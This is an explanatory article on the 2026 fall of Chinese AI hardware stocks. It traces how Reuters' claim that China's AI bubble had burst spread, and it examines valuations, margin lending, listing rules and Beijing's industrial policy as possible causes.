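# China's 2026 AI stock crash and the claim that its AI bubble has burst

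## What is China's AI bubble, and who says it has burst?

"China's AI bubble" is what journalists and fund managers call the steep rise, up to the end of June 2026, in the share prices of Chinese companies that make chips, robots and other hardware for artificial intelligence. Prices then crashed, and by late October the STAR 50, an index of 50 large technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen about 40% in less than four months. Reuters put the loss at about $480 billion and concluded on 26 October that the bubble had already burst. Newspapers reprinted its analysis the next day, and The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) has the full text. Within two weeks other publications had repeated the claim, softened it or asked whether it was true.

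The claim is about the stock market and does not depend on how many people use Chinese AI models. Reuters named Unitree, which makes humanoid robots; the chipmakers CXMT, MetaX and Moore Threads; and Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical modules that turn electrical signals into light so that data-centre machines can exchange data over fibre. None of these companies is known for an AI model.

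Share prices, company results and technical ability can also move in different directions. TNW's *Chinese profits rose 25.7%. The CSI 300 fell 9%* contrasts rising profits with falling share prices in its headline, which also reports a 29% fall in the STAR 50. ChinaTechNews's *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) describes a technical success for China that was bad news for shares: in July, chip stocks tumbled after the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3.

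### Prices, values and indexes

Market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A company with 100 million shares at 50 yuan has a market value of 5 billion yuan. If the price drops to 30 yuan, the company loses 2 billion yuan of market value, but no money leaves its bank account, and a shareholder who paid 20 yuan still has a gain. Headlines about billions "wiped out" refer to this kind of loss, which is calculated by applying the latest trading price to every share, including shares that nobody sold.

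A stock index combines the share prices of a group of companies into one number, usually giving bigger companies more weight. For example, an index of two companies, one worth 90 billion yuan and the other 10 billion, might start at 1,000 points. If the bigger company's shares fall 20% and the smaller one's rise 20%, their combined value drops from 100 billion yuan to 84 billion. The index then falls 16% to 840, even though half its companies rose.

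In mid-2026, a writer's choice of index could determine whether Chinese stocks appeared to be rising or falling. On 30 June, with the STAR 50 near its peak, *China misses out on AI boom* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a 15% fall in MSCI China. This index, popular with foreign funds, gives heavy weight to the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba, which had dropped more than 29%. Three days later, *‘Big Short’ 2.0?* (Wu, 2026) reported that China's AI stocks had risen 65% in the first half of the year. Both reports can be right, because Tencent and Alibaba trade in Hong Kong and the STAR 50 contains neither.

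Four mainland indexes come up again and again in accounts of the crash:

| Index | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| STAR 50 | 50 large, liquid companies on the STAR Market, the board for science and technology companies that the Shanghai Stock Exchange opened in 2019. Chip and AI hardware makers dominate it. |
| STAR Composite | A broader range of STAR Market shares. Its levels and daily moves differ from those of the STAR 50. |
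| ChiNext | Shares on Shenzhen's board for growth companies, which is also called ChiNext. |
| CSI 300 | 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, from every kind of business. |

Innolight and Eoptolink fell roughly 60%, among the worst falls that Reuters cited. Both trade on ChiNext, so their losses are not part of the STAR 50's 40% fall.

A drawdown is the percentage fall from a previous high. An index that climbs from 1,000 to 2,000 and then drops to 1,200 has a drawdown of 40% but is still 20% above its starting point. It would need to gain 67% to regain its high. Traders call a drawdown of at least 20% a bear market, and by that rule the CSI 300 entered one on 22 October, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion*.

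Investors' results also depend on when they bought. If a basket of shares worth 100 yuan in January gained 65% by June and then lost 40%, it would be worth 99 yuan. Somebody who held it from January would be about where they began, while somebody who bought at the end of June would have lost 40% of their money. This is only a rough guide, because the 65% and 40% figures describe different baskets.

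The price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. If a share costs 100 yuan and the company earned 1 yuan per share over the past year, the trailing ratio is 100. If analysts forecast a profit of 2 yuan per share for next year, the forward ratio is 50. Reuters put the STAR 50 at around 100 times trailing earnings in late October, down from a high of nearly 250. It put the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on America's Nasdaq exchange, at about 30.

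Most retellings missed that these figures point to rising profits, because the ratio of price to profit fell faster than the price. If the index cost 250 yuan per yuan of profit at its peak, a 40% fall takes the price to 150 yuan. For the ratio to be 100 at that price, profit must have risen from 1 yuan to 1.5. This estimate is rough, since Reuters gave round numbers and the ratio may have peaked on a different day from the index.

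In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A company that sells 100 million new shares at 10 yuan raises 1 billion yuan. If the price rises 400% on the first day, as Moore Threads' did in 2025, the shares trade at 50 yuan, but the gain goes to whoever got shares in the offering, and the company still has its 1 billion. If the price later halves to 25 yuan, those investors still have two and a half times their money, while anyone who bought at 50 has lost half. Getting shares at the offer price is mostly luck. When Unitree listed in August, small investors ordered 8,000 shares for every one on offer to them, so nearly all who wanted the stock had to buy it afterwards on the open market, where its price had halved by late October.

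Mainland Chinese companies can have two main kinds of shares: A-shares, which trade on the mainland, and H-shares, which trade in Hong Kong. One company can have both at different prices, because China's limits on moving money across the border keep investors from buying the cheaper shares and selling the more expensive ones. A company with 800 million A-shares at 12 yuan and 200 million H-shares at the equivalent of 9 yuan has a market value of 11.4 billion yuan. Valuing all its shares at the A-share price would give 12 billion yuan. A much-quoted estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs, that AI stocks made up 42% of China's market value and 57% of its trading, covers both kinds of shares, whereas the indexes in the table cover only A-shares.

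### The Reuters analysis

People were already talking about a bubble before the crash. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, used the word for China's venture capital, where investors pass risk along like children in a Chinese party game passing a flower until a drum stops. At the start of July, Wu noted growing scepticism about the listed companies and a warning from Michael Burry, the American hedge fund manager of *The Big Short*, about a global AI bubble. The first reaction to the selling was calm. In mid-July, when the STAR 50 had dropped more than 10% in two weeks, Zhang (2026), in *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters*, thought the pullback might be short-lived, given strong AI earnings and foreign investors' growing interest in Chinese assets.

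Reuters presented the long slide as a finished event. Its analysis opened with the 40% and $480 billion figures that nearly everyone repeated afterwards, and called the crash an "ill omen for wobbly world markets". Beijing had wanted a "slow bull", a market that rises steadily and draws household savings into the companies building China's AI industry. The fund manager Dong Baozhen said it got a "speculative crazy bull" instead. Chen Wensheng, a small business owner on the island of Hainan, told Reuters that apparent official support for companies like Unitree had emboldened him to buy. He and his friends were now sitting on losses.

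The Reuters article is much less certain than its headline. It found no obvious trigger for the selling, but reported that traders suspected high prices, tax bills, and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment in data centres. It also included more optimistic views. Goldman Sachs had put Innolight and CXMT on a new list of recommended stocks that same month, and William Bratton, a strategist at BNP Paribas Securities, saw buying opportunities for careful investors.

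The 40% figure deserves more trust than the $480 billion because anyone can check it against a price chart. Reuters did not explain how it calculated the $480 billion, or exactly which companies and dates it included. If both figures describe the same 50 companies, those companies were worth about $1.2 trillion at the peak, which is at least plausible.

### How the claim spread

Much of the later coverage repeated the same article. AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) used the article's headline and opening on 27 October. In Russia, Life.ru's *Пузырь лопнул с треском* (2026), roughly "The bubble burst with a bang", gave both figures and credited Reuters. ChinaTechNews also repeated the figures and Dong's quotation, and added, without naming a source, a much larger loss of $2.4 trillion for all mainland shares since May.

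On 29 October, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA posed the claim as a question in *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026). It reported analysts' opinion that the downturn did not necessarily spell trouble for China's AI ambitions or the global market, which is nearly the opposite of the "ill omen". But a day later, in *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%*, Chang (2026) of the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes gave the same two figures, counted from a June peak, and wrote that they cast a shadow over Beijing's push for technological leadership. Neither figure supports that inference from share prices to technological capability.

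By early November two explainers had taken the claim to a wider public. D'Silva (2026) wrote the first, *Has China's AI bubble already burst?*, for the Indian financial newsletter Finshots on 2 November. D'Silva starts with the worldwide gap between the revenue AI needs and the revenue it earns. By one estimate the industry needs around $600 billion a year to earn an adequate return on its hardware, while customers will spend about $64 billion on generative AI in 2026. Some of the industry's revenue is also money that technology giants invested in AI start-ups and got back as payment for computing. On this account, China's market fell first because state-backed funds poured money into chipmakers, robot companies and AI labs, and millions of small investors took that as official approval. With shares at nearly 250 times earnings, a small disappointment was enough to set off a fall. One came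 when Unitree's first results after listing showed that net profit had fallen 17% and research and development costs had doubled. D'Silva expects price wars next, as in solar panels and electric cars, where subsidies drew too many companies into the same business. D'Silva also draws a comparison with the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s to argue that a technology can change the economy without enriching the companies that build its infrastructure.

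D'Silva's account is coherent, but its central revenue gap is a global estimate and the spending spree it describes is American. For China, D'Silva relies mostly on the Reuters material, some of it second-hand. The $480 billion figure comes through the Indian newspaper Mint and was relabelled "investor wealth" along the way, which would be accurate only if every holder had bought at the top. The price war is a forecast, similar to one Reuters reported from the fund manager Wang Zhuo, who expected chipmakers to end up like "all other Chinese manufacturers". That outcome depends on whether advanced chips become as easy to overproduce as solar panels, and D'Silva offers no evidence on that.

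The second explainer, *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (Schwartz, 2026), appeared in the American edition of The Week on 6 November. The Week digests other publications, and Schwartz quotes the Reuters analysis for the crash and the $480 billion figure. The new material comes from the Financial Times, which thought that China's "AI exuberance" may "already have come and gone" and traced this partly to how Chinese AI companies earn money. Western firms charge for access to proprietary models, while Chinese labs more readily give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run, and charge for processing power instead. The result is fierce price competition on both sides of the Pacific and doubt over whether revenue can pay for ever more powerful models.

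Schwartz's argument explains why China might differ from America, which the figures alone do not. But it applies better to the labs than to the companies whose shares crashed. Hardware makers dominate the STAR 50, and cheap models hurt them only if the labs and cloud companies buy less equipment as a result. Free models could just as well attract more users, and serving them would take more chips.

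The main independent opinions about the crash as a whole are the Financial Times remark and the views of the analysts in CNA. The other accounts rely on one measurement by one agency. That measurement may still be right, but the seven articles that repeat it count as only one piece of evidence.

They also disagree about whether the bursting is over. The Reuters headline says the bubble has "already burst", while Dong, the fund manager in the same article, sees it "bursting". Schwartz also says it "is bursting". D'Silva asks in the title whether it has burst, says in the introduction that it "may have", and a few paragraphs later explains why it burst first. Saying the bubble has burst implies that the worst of the fall is over and the remaining prices are more or less reasonable, while saying it is bursting implies that more losses are on the way. Despite its headline, Reuters reported investors'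 fear that the sell-off could get worse, with the STAR 50 still at more than three times the Nasdaq 100's price-earnings ratio.

A month later, Faisal (2026) made a similar claim based on different numbers in *China's AI Bubble Has Burst*, a piece on the small Pakistani site Paktechstan. He cited data compiled by Bloomberg showing that the STAR 50, ChiNext and the Hang Seng Tech, an index of technology companies listed in Hong Kong, had together lost about $1.7 trillion since the end of June. On 25 November the CSI 300 closed at its lowest since June 2025, so the earlier claim that the bubble had "already burst" was a month too early, at least for the broad market.

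## How did Chinese AI shares become so expensive?

The rally began with a rescue of the whole Chinese stock market and at first had little to do with AI. On 24 September 2024, with property prices falling and households reluctant to spend, China's central bank announced interest-rate cuts and 800 billion yuan of cheap credit for buying shares. Reuters dates the boom from that announcement. The STAR 50 index was then at about 650 points, well below its starting level of 1,000 at the end of 2019. By 30 June 2026 it had more than tripled.

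| Date | STAR 50, in points |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024, before the stimulus | about 650 |
| End of 2024 | about 990 |
| Mid-2025 | about 1,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,344 |
| End of March 2026 | about 1,260 |
| 25 May 2026 | nearly 1,900 |
| 30 June 2026 | 2,208 |

About 60% of the points that the index gained in those 21 months came in the last three. The last figure is the closing level reported by the business news service 第一财经 (Yicai) in *今日股市0630丨科创50指数半年大涨超60%* (2026). The level for the end of 2025 is calculated from the first-half gain of 64.25% in 中新经纬's *A股半年收官* (2026), and the March level from the rise of about 75% between April and June in Free Press Journal's *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value*.

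### DeepSeek's delayed effect

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Investors in China concluded from R1 that Chinese labs could compete despite American limits on chip exports. DeepSeek has no listed shares, so they bought shares in other companies, starting with internet firms listed in Hong Kong. By late February the Hang Seng Tech index had risen more than 30% from its January low.

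The STAR 50 mostly missed this rise, and in mid-2025 it was barely above its level at the start of the year. It jumped in August, when DeepSeek said that a number format in its new V3.1 model suited the next generation of Chinese-made chips. On 22 August the STAR 50 gained more than 8%, and the AI chip designer Cambricon gained 20%, the daily limit for established STAR Market shares. The prospect of Chinese models running on Chinese chips seems to have lifted hardware shares more than the quality of R1 did.

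Profits grew much more slowly than prices. Yicai's *China’s Star Market Index Surges Over 48% Since January Debut* reported that profits at 576 companies in the STAR Composite, the broader index, rose 7.1% in the first nine months of 2025. If the price rises 48% and profit 7.1%, investors are paying 38% more for each yuan of profit. Growth in profit and revenue can explain only a small part of the index's rise, although the finance professor Tian Lihui told Yicai that the rise reflected robust growth in both.

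### Four listings

Moore Threads and MetaX design graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and hope to replace its products in China. Both were still losing money when they listed on the STAR Market. Moore Threads sold its shares at 114.28 yuan, and they closed at about 600 on their first day, 5 December 2025, a gain of 425%. MetaX's shares rose from 104.66 yuan to about 830 on their first day, 17 December, a gain of 693%. The Reuters analysis gives these gains as 400% and 700%.

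First-day gains that large reflect the offer price as well as the company. Chinese regulators have long discouraged high offer prices, so big jumps are common on the mainland, and many people apply for every new share they can get.

Two AI labs listed in Hong Kong a few weeks later and had smaller first-day gains. Zhipu, which trades as Knowledge Atlas Technology, rose 13% on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax rose 109% the next day. Professional investors have more influence over prices in Hong Kong and short selling is easier there, which may account for some of the difference, but a comparison of four companies in two lines of business can't prove it. Neither lab was in the STAR 50. By late July both were preparing to list on the STAR Market as well, according to 第一财经's *智向未来* (2026), a report on the board's first seven years.

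### The last three months

The STAR 50 fell about 6% in the first quarter of 2026, while conflict in the Middle East drove up oil prices. The 75% gain is therefore measured from a low point.

On 6 May, the first trading day after a holiday, an index of Chinese chipmakers jumped 9% to a record. The Star's *China blue-chip index hits 4-year high as tech stocks surge* (2026) linked investors' mood to reports that Huawei expected its AI-chip revenue to grow at least 60% that year. It also reported that 2025 profits at ChiNext and STAR Market companies had risen 20%. Global Times' *China's tech-heavy STAR 50 Index hits a new record high* (2026) reported that the STAR 50 rose 9% during the session to a record. But Zhang, in *‘China’s Nasdaq’ nears record high as strong tech momentum buoys Asian stocks*, reported a rise of 5.5%, which left the index just short of its 2020 high. Zhang may have been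 writing earlier in the day.

The index fell 5% on 1 June, then rose 8.8% in the week before the Dragon Boat holiday. Jiang Yifan, an analyst quoted in City News Service's *China Stock Markets Rally on Tech Shares, Prospects for Middle East Peace* (2026), attributed the rise to "clear signals from Chinese authorities" of more support for technology. On 26 June the index was falling again. Zhang (2026), in *Hang Seng Index heads for worst week in over a year*, described investors as already wary of frothy valuations and demanding more evidence that AI would earn back its costs. The index rose nearly 5% and 3.85% over the next two trading days, and Cambricon's market value passed 1 trillion yuan on the second day, 30 June.

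The index's highest close was 2,207.86, on 30 June. On 1 July it rose more than 2% before turning negative, according to a headline listed in 每日经济新闻's *科创50涨超1% 此前跌超2%* (2026). A rise of that size would have put it briefly above 2,250. It closed that day at 2,153.04, as 金融界's *A股收评：沪指全天冲高回落，科创50指数跌2.48％* (2026) reported. Analysts usually measure from closing prices, so 30 June is a better date for the peak than 1 July, although some individual companies peaked in July.

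The boom left out much of the market. In the first half of 2026 ChiNext rose 36%, but the Shanghai Composite, which covers nearly every share in Shanghai, rose only 3.2%. The Hang Seng Tech fell 18.9%, and one likely reason, according to Hong Kong's regulator as cited by The Standard, is that the city has no large chip stocks. In Yicai's *Chinese Equity Market Turnover Doubles in First Half on Tech Stocks* (2026), a Shanghai fund manager said that colleagues now spent most of their time studying optical modules, AI chips and memory, and held fewer and fewer meetings about consumer and property companies. The manager thought investors had stopped looking at those companies, but did not think the companies were bad.

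Caixin (2026) reported that the mainland-listed electronics sector was worth 27.6 trillion yuan by the end of June, nearly twice as much as the banking sector, which it had overtaken earlier that year.

### How buying led to more buying

Small investors do most of the trading on the mainland, with estimates ranging from about 60% to 90% depending on the year and method. An individual needs 500,000 yuan and two years' trading experience to buy STAR Market shares directly, but anyone with a brokerage account can buy a fund that holds them.

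These buyers were competing for few shares. Moore Threads sold 70 million shares, about 15% of the company, and its existing owners had to wait before selling theirs. At the first day's closing price, the 70 million shares were worth about 42 billion yuan, and trading in them valued the whole company at about 280 billion yuan. Lock-ups also kept some of the 70 million off the market. New listings were scarce too. The STAR Market added more than 100 companies a year in its first four years but only about 20 a year in the next three, according to 第一财经, so new money went mostly into shares that were already listed.

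Normally, someone who thinks a share is too expensive can borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. In July 2024 China's regulator closed the main channel through which brokers obtained shares for this. 中国经济周刊's *增超76%！两融新开户，最新数据出炉* (2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 investors had borrowed 3 trillion yuan to buy shares, but only 22.4 billion yuan worth of shares to sell. Borrowing to bet on a rise was thus about 134 times borrowing to bet on a fall. Sceptics could sell shares they already owned, but those who owned none could do little beyond not buying.

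Index funds buy shares regardless of price. When an investor puts 100 yuan into a STAR 50 fund, the fund spends it on the 50 companies in proportion to their weights in the index, and the companies that have risen most tend to have the biggest weights. Insurers, brokers and bank wealth products were among the buyers of such funds, Yicai reported. Rising prices alone don't force a fund to buy more, though, because the shares it already holds rise too. The STAR 50 also limits each company to 10% of the index at its quarterly reviews, which can force funds to sell shares that have risen. Index funds added to demand, but by July 2026 those tracking STAR Market indexes held more than 310 billion yuan, about 2.4% of the board's total value, which is too little to account for most of the rise.

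Borrowed money did more to turn rising prices into further buying. Suppose an investor owns shares worth 100,000 yuan and borrows another 100,000 to buy more. If prices rise 50%, the shares are worth 300,000 yuan, and the investor's equity after subtracting the loan has doubled to 200,000. With a margin requirement of 100%, the investor can then borrow another 100,000 yuan to buy more of the same shares, which can push prices up again. In practice, brokers value shares used as collateral at less than their market price, so the effect is smaller.

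The total that investors owed, which the Chinese statistics combine with the small amount of shares borrowed for short selling, more than doubled in under two years:

| Date | Margin balance, in trillion yuan |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024, before the stimulus | about 1.4 |
| End of 2024 | about 1.9 |
| 5 August 2025 | 2.0 |
| Mid-September 2025 | 2.41 |
| Start of 2026 | 2.54 |
| End of March 2026 | 2.61 |
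| 11 May 2026 | 2.83 |
| 23 June 2026 | 3.00 |

The September 2025 figure comes from Yicai's *China’s Margin Trading Hits Record High as Stocks Rally Before Pullback*, and the May 2026 figure from Caixin's *China Stock Margin Trading Hits Record* (2026). Most of the other 2026 figures come from *复盘2026年上半年两融市场* (王, 2026), a review of margin lending in the first half of the year. On 19 January 2026, the exchanges raised the margin requirement for new loans from 80% to 100%, so that 100 yuan of collateral supported 100 yuan of borrowing instead of 125. Borrowing then hardly grew until the end of April, when it began rising quickly again.

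Much of the borrowed money went into AI hardware. Investors' net margin buying of electronics shares came to 269.7 billion yuan in the half-year, equal to nearly 60% of the increase in the total margin balance. Innolight, which makes optical modules, had the largest margin balance of any company, at 43.8 billion yuan, and its share price had risen more than 80% since January. Meanwhile, investors were paying back loans on carmakers' shares. JAC Motors' share price fell more than 40% as its shareholders repaid 5 billion yuan. These figures don't show whether the borrowing moved prices, since investors also borrow to buy shares that are already rising.

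Many commentators thought the margin debt was safe. It had passed the record of 2015, when a boom on borrowed money ended in a crash, but Caixin's analysts pointed out that much of the lending in that boom had happened outside the exchanges. At the end of June 2026 margin debt equalled 2.85% of the value of tradable shares, against 4.27% at the 2015 peak. The average margin account held assets worth 296% of its debt, and brokers typically start to worry at around 140%. Prices would have to fall by about half before the average account reached that level.

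The danger of forced selling was greatest for people who had borrowed late to buy the most popular shares, and market-wide averages don't show their position. An investor who had just borrowed the maximum would start at 200% and reach 140% if the shares fell by only 30%. Rising share prices also make both measures look safer, because the shares behind the loans appear to be worth more.

Foreign investors played a smaller part. Their holdings of A-shares reached a record of more than 4 trillion yuan, according to Global Times' *Foreign investors' holdings of Chinese A-shares* (2026), but the whole market had been worth over 100 trillion yuan since the previous August. Free Press Journal's figures imply that less than 180 billion yuan came in through the Hong Kong trading link between April and June.

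### Goldman's 42% and 57%

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI shares made up 42% of market value and 57% of turnover, according to Reuters. If so, AI shares traded about 1.8 times as much as other shares, relative to their market value.

Other counts are lower. In June Wu Qing, the head of China's securities regulator, said technology companies made up more than 30% of A-share market value, according to Xinhua's *Tech sector accounts for over 30 pct of A-share market cap* (2026). Caixin found that electronics and telecoms accounted for nearly 30% of mainland trading in the first half. Goldman's figures include Hong Kong, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the large gap in turnover. The bank must have counted many companies outside those two sectors as AI shares, but Reuters did not say which companies or give the date of the count. The estimate does show how hard it was for an ordinary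 investor in Chinese shares to avoid AI, but it doesn't measure how much of the market makes AI products.

### What 250 times earnings implied

On 30 June, Free Press Journal put the STAR 50 at more than 80 times forecast profits, without naming a source. Reuters put the index's peak at nearly 250 times trailing profits, about 3.1 times as high, so analysts were expecting profits to roughly triple, probably within about a year.

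This works only if both ratios are from the same date, and Reuters did not date its figure. They are probably from the same date or close to it. Chinese companies must publish first-quarter results by the end of April and half-year results by the end of August. Between those deadlines the profits in a trailing ratio barely change, so the ratio rises and falls with the price, which peaked on 30 June.

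At the 20% growth that ChiNext and STAR Market companies managed in 2025, profits would take six years to triple. But a total that includes losses can grow very fast when those losses shrink. If one company earns 3 billion yuan and another loses 2 billion, their combined profit is 1 billion. If the second breaks even the next year, combined profit triples, even though the first earns no more than before and the second still makes no profit. Data providers differ in how they treat losses, and neither article explained its method.

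The Nasdaq 100 traded at about 30 times trailing and 21 times forward earnings in October. The STAR 50 at its peak was about eight times as expensive relative to trailing earnings and four times as expensive relative to forward earnings. The forward comparison is fairer to fast-growing companies, but it depends on the forecasts being right. Even if profits had tripled as expected, the STAR 50 would have ended up more than 60% below its peak if investors had then valued it like the Nasdaq 100, at 30 times trailing earnings.

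On 1 July, 金融界 quoted the broker 财信证券 (Chasing Securities) as warning that technology shares' huge gains already reflected high hopes for profits, which companies might not meet. In the same article, another broker, 东兴证券 (Dongxing Securities), said the shares' upward trend had not changed.

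## How far was Beijing's push for AI a cause?

The Chinese government wanted AI companies to grow and share prices to rise, and until the end of June 2026 it got both. Its policies could have inflated prices in four ways. It put public money into companies, made listing easier for unprofitable ones, named AI as a national priority, and encouraged households to buy shares. The money and the listing rules explain little of the rise. Official encouragement probably explains more, but it worked through investors' beliefs, which are hard to measure.

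People who blame the state usually argue that small investors took its backing as a guarantee, or at least, in D'Silva's words, an "official stamp of approval", and overpaid. They say too many similar companies then got money, and competition will eat up the profits investors were paying for.

State funds did buy in, but it is harder to show that small investors saw this as a guarantee. Chen Wensheng, a business owner interviewed by Reuters, cited only apparent official support. 第一财经 quoted Shen Meng of the investment firm Chanson & Co., who thought that people buying robot shares were mostly trading on a theme and that policy-driven optimism helped hold prices up. Neither mentioned a guarantee. Official support can also be a good reason to pay more for shares, because a company that will get cheap loans and government orders should have higher future profits.

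### Public money

The announced sums were very large:

| Fund | Announced size | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third national chip fund, May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | AI companies |
| State venture-capital guidance fund, December 2025 | 100 billion yuan from central government, meant to attract about 1 trillion in all | Young technology companies |
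| City funds in Beijing (from 2023) and Shanghai (2024) | About 100 billion yuan each | Several industries, including AI |

Much less had been spent. State banks promised about a third of the chip fund's capital and expect to contribute it over ten years. By early 2025 the fund had assigned 93 billion and 71 billion yuan to two investment vehicles, and about 60 billion to the AI fund. The AI fund's 60 billion is therefore already part of the 344 billion, and adding the two would count it twice. The chip fund publishes no regular accounts, so the amount that has reached companies has to be worked out from their own filings.

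Even the full amounts look small next to the stock market. Margin debt grew by about 460 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than the chip fund plans to invest over its whole life. The STAR Market was worth roughly 13 trillion yuan. The guidance fund could hardly have bought STAR 50 shares, because its rules direct it to start-ups worth less than 500 million yuan. State funds also sell shares, which tends to push prices down, and the first national chip fund, set up in 2014, has been reducing its stakes in listed companies for years.

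Public money mattered much more to whether the companies existed at all. The city of Hefei and the second national chip fund are among the biggest shareholders in the memory-chip maker CXMT, which spent years building expensive factories before it could earn a profit. Without such investors, there might have been no CXMT shares to buy. But their support doesn't establish whether the shares were worth what people paid for them in June.

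### Listing rules

In June 2025 Wu Qing, the head of China's securities regulator, announced a new "growth tier" of the STAR Market for unprofitable companies and extended to AI companies a listing route that requires neither profit nor revenue. Moore Threads and MetaX, both losing money, listed that December. The timing suggests that the reform led to their listings but does not prove it.

Moore Threads and MetaX could have listed under the old rules. Since 2019 the STAR Market has accepted loss-making companies with yearly revenue of at least 300 million yuan and an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan. In 2024 Moore Threads had revenue of 438 million yuan and MetaX had 743 million. But approval became faster. The exchange's listing committee cleared Moore Threads 88 days after it applied, and later cleared Unitree in 73 days.

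Faster approval should lower prices if anything, since it gives buyers more shares to choose from. The state probably did more to raise prices by holding listings back. New STAR Market shares have been scarce since August 2023, when regulators slowed new offerings to support a falling market. Regulators had often restricted listings before. Xiong (2021), in a lecture on Chinese financial policy, counted nine suspensions of new listings since 1992.

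The reform could still have raised prices indirectly, as a sign that the regulator favoured AI companies.

### Official signals

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" programme on 26 August 2025. The programme's targets are more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it has no budget. Two months later the Communist Party leadership published its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, covering 2026 to 2030. They included "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and listed AI-powered robots as an industry of the future. The national legislature adopted the plan in March 2026.

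The timing of these documents is weak evidence either way on whether they drove prices. The STAR 50 jumped 8% in August 2025 after DeepSeek's remark about Chinese chips, four days before the AI Plus programme was published. The index fell about 6% in the quarter when the legislature adopted the five-year plan. This timing is odd if the documents drove prices, but investors may have known what was coming. The premier had used the phrase "AI Plus" in a speech in March 2024, and a widely expected announcement needn't move prices on the day.

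China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026) compared industries instead. In the week to 17 August 2026, the STAR 50 rose 2.9% while the Shanghai Composite gained 0.4%. New figures showed retail sales up only 0.6% in July from a year earlier, and investment in factories, buildings and equipment down 6.7% over seven months. The magazine saw "selective confidence" in Beijing's industrial strategy and called the technology rally policy-driven. But it reported that chip shares had jumped that Monday on strong earnings, so investors could have been responding to profits rather than policy. AI hardware shares had also risen steeply in South Korea and Taiwan, where Beijing's plans matter much less. Electric cars are also an official priority in China, yet JAC Motors' shares slumped during the AI boom.

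Officials also gave warnings. On 27 November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said China had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, more than half of which were start-ups or had come from other industries. Li warned that near-identical robots could flood the market and leave less room for research. Nine months later, investors rushed to buy Unitree shares anyway. Some may have ignored the warning, while others may have thought a shake-out would help the market leader.

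After Unitree's debut, *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry. Pan thought a real robot boom could come next year or in a decade, which is far from a guarantee.

### The "slow bull"

Chinese households have more than 160 trillion yuan in bank deposits. The government wanted some of that money in shares, where it could finance companies and, if prices rose, make households feel richer. In January 2025 regulators told large state insurers to put 30% of each year's new premiums into A-shares, and mutual funds to increase their A-share holdings by at least 10% a year for three years. Wu expected this to bring in at least several hundred billion yuan a year.

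Unlike the chip fund, this money could buy ordinary listed shares, and others might buy first in anticipation of it. But the campaign covered the whole market, which fits the Shanghai Composite's rise of about half between September 2024 and June 2026. In the first half of 2026, though, that index barely rose while the STAR 50 soared. The campaign can help explain why Chinese shares recovered, but not why so much money went into AI hardware in the last three months.

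One link between Beijing's push for AI and the crash is that officials wanted technology companies to make up more of the stock market's value. Wu presented their growing share as an achievement. Leo Wang, a partner at Qianchuang Capital, told Reuters that too much emphasis on this share had distorted investment, creating a "severe bubble" in some sectors and drawing money out of others.

The government also tried to slow the rise. It raised the margin requirement in January 2026. From July 2025 the exchanges applied stricter rules, and in some cases higher fees, to high-frequency traders, defined as those placing or cancelling at least 300 orders a second or 20,000 a day. Reuters reported that state-backed investors sold shares during rallies to limit the gains, but it gave no amounts.

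This is good evidence that Beijing did not want the price rises of May and June 2026, but weaker evidence that it didn't help cause them. The higher margin requirement held back borrowing only until the end of April. A government that sells when prices are too high may also lead investors to expect it to buy when they are too low. The state bought during the crash of 2015 and again in the autumn of 2026.

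### Watching Beijing instead of the accounts

*China's Model of Managing the Financial System* (Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong, 2022) analyzes what happens when a government regularly trades to steady a market. In the model, "noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects, while other investors hold shares for a short time and dislike risk. The government sells when the noise traders buy and buys when they sell.

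A stripped-down version shows why this can help. Suppose noise traders sell one unit of shares and the price must drop by *p* before other investors will buy it. Those investors will soon want to sell, at a price that the next noise traders will have moved again. Let *R* be the return on safe savings including the original sum (1.03 if the interest rate is 3%), *γ* the investors' dislike of risk, *D* the variance of dividends and *S* the variance of noise trading. Then:

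*Rp = γ(D + p²S)*

*p* is on both sides of the equation because volatile prices make investors more reluctant to buy, which makes prices more volatile. If *R*, *γ* and *D* are all 1, *p* is about 1 when there is hardly any noise trading. It rises to 1.25 when *S* is 0.16 and to 2 when *S* is 0.25. Above 0.25 the equation has no solution, so no stable price will bring in enough buyers and the market breaks down. If *S* is 0.36 and the government absorbs half of every noise trade, *S* drops to 0.09, because variance is proportional to the square of trade size. The market then works again, with *p* at about 1.11.

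In the full model, government trading also has a drawback. The government can't tell exactly which trades are noise, so it makes mistakes, and these move prices too. Investors then have to choose between studying companies and studying the government. The more of them try to guess the government's next trade, the more those guesses affect the price, and the more everyone else gains by guessing too. Brunnermeier and colleagues showed that investors' attention can shift entirely to the government. Prices may then be steadier but contain less information about companies.

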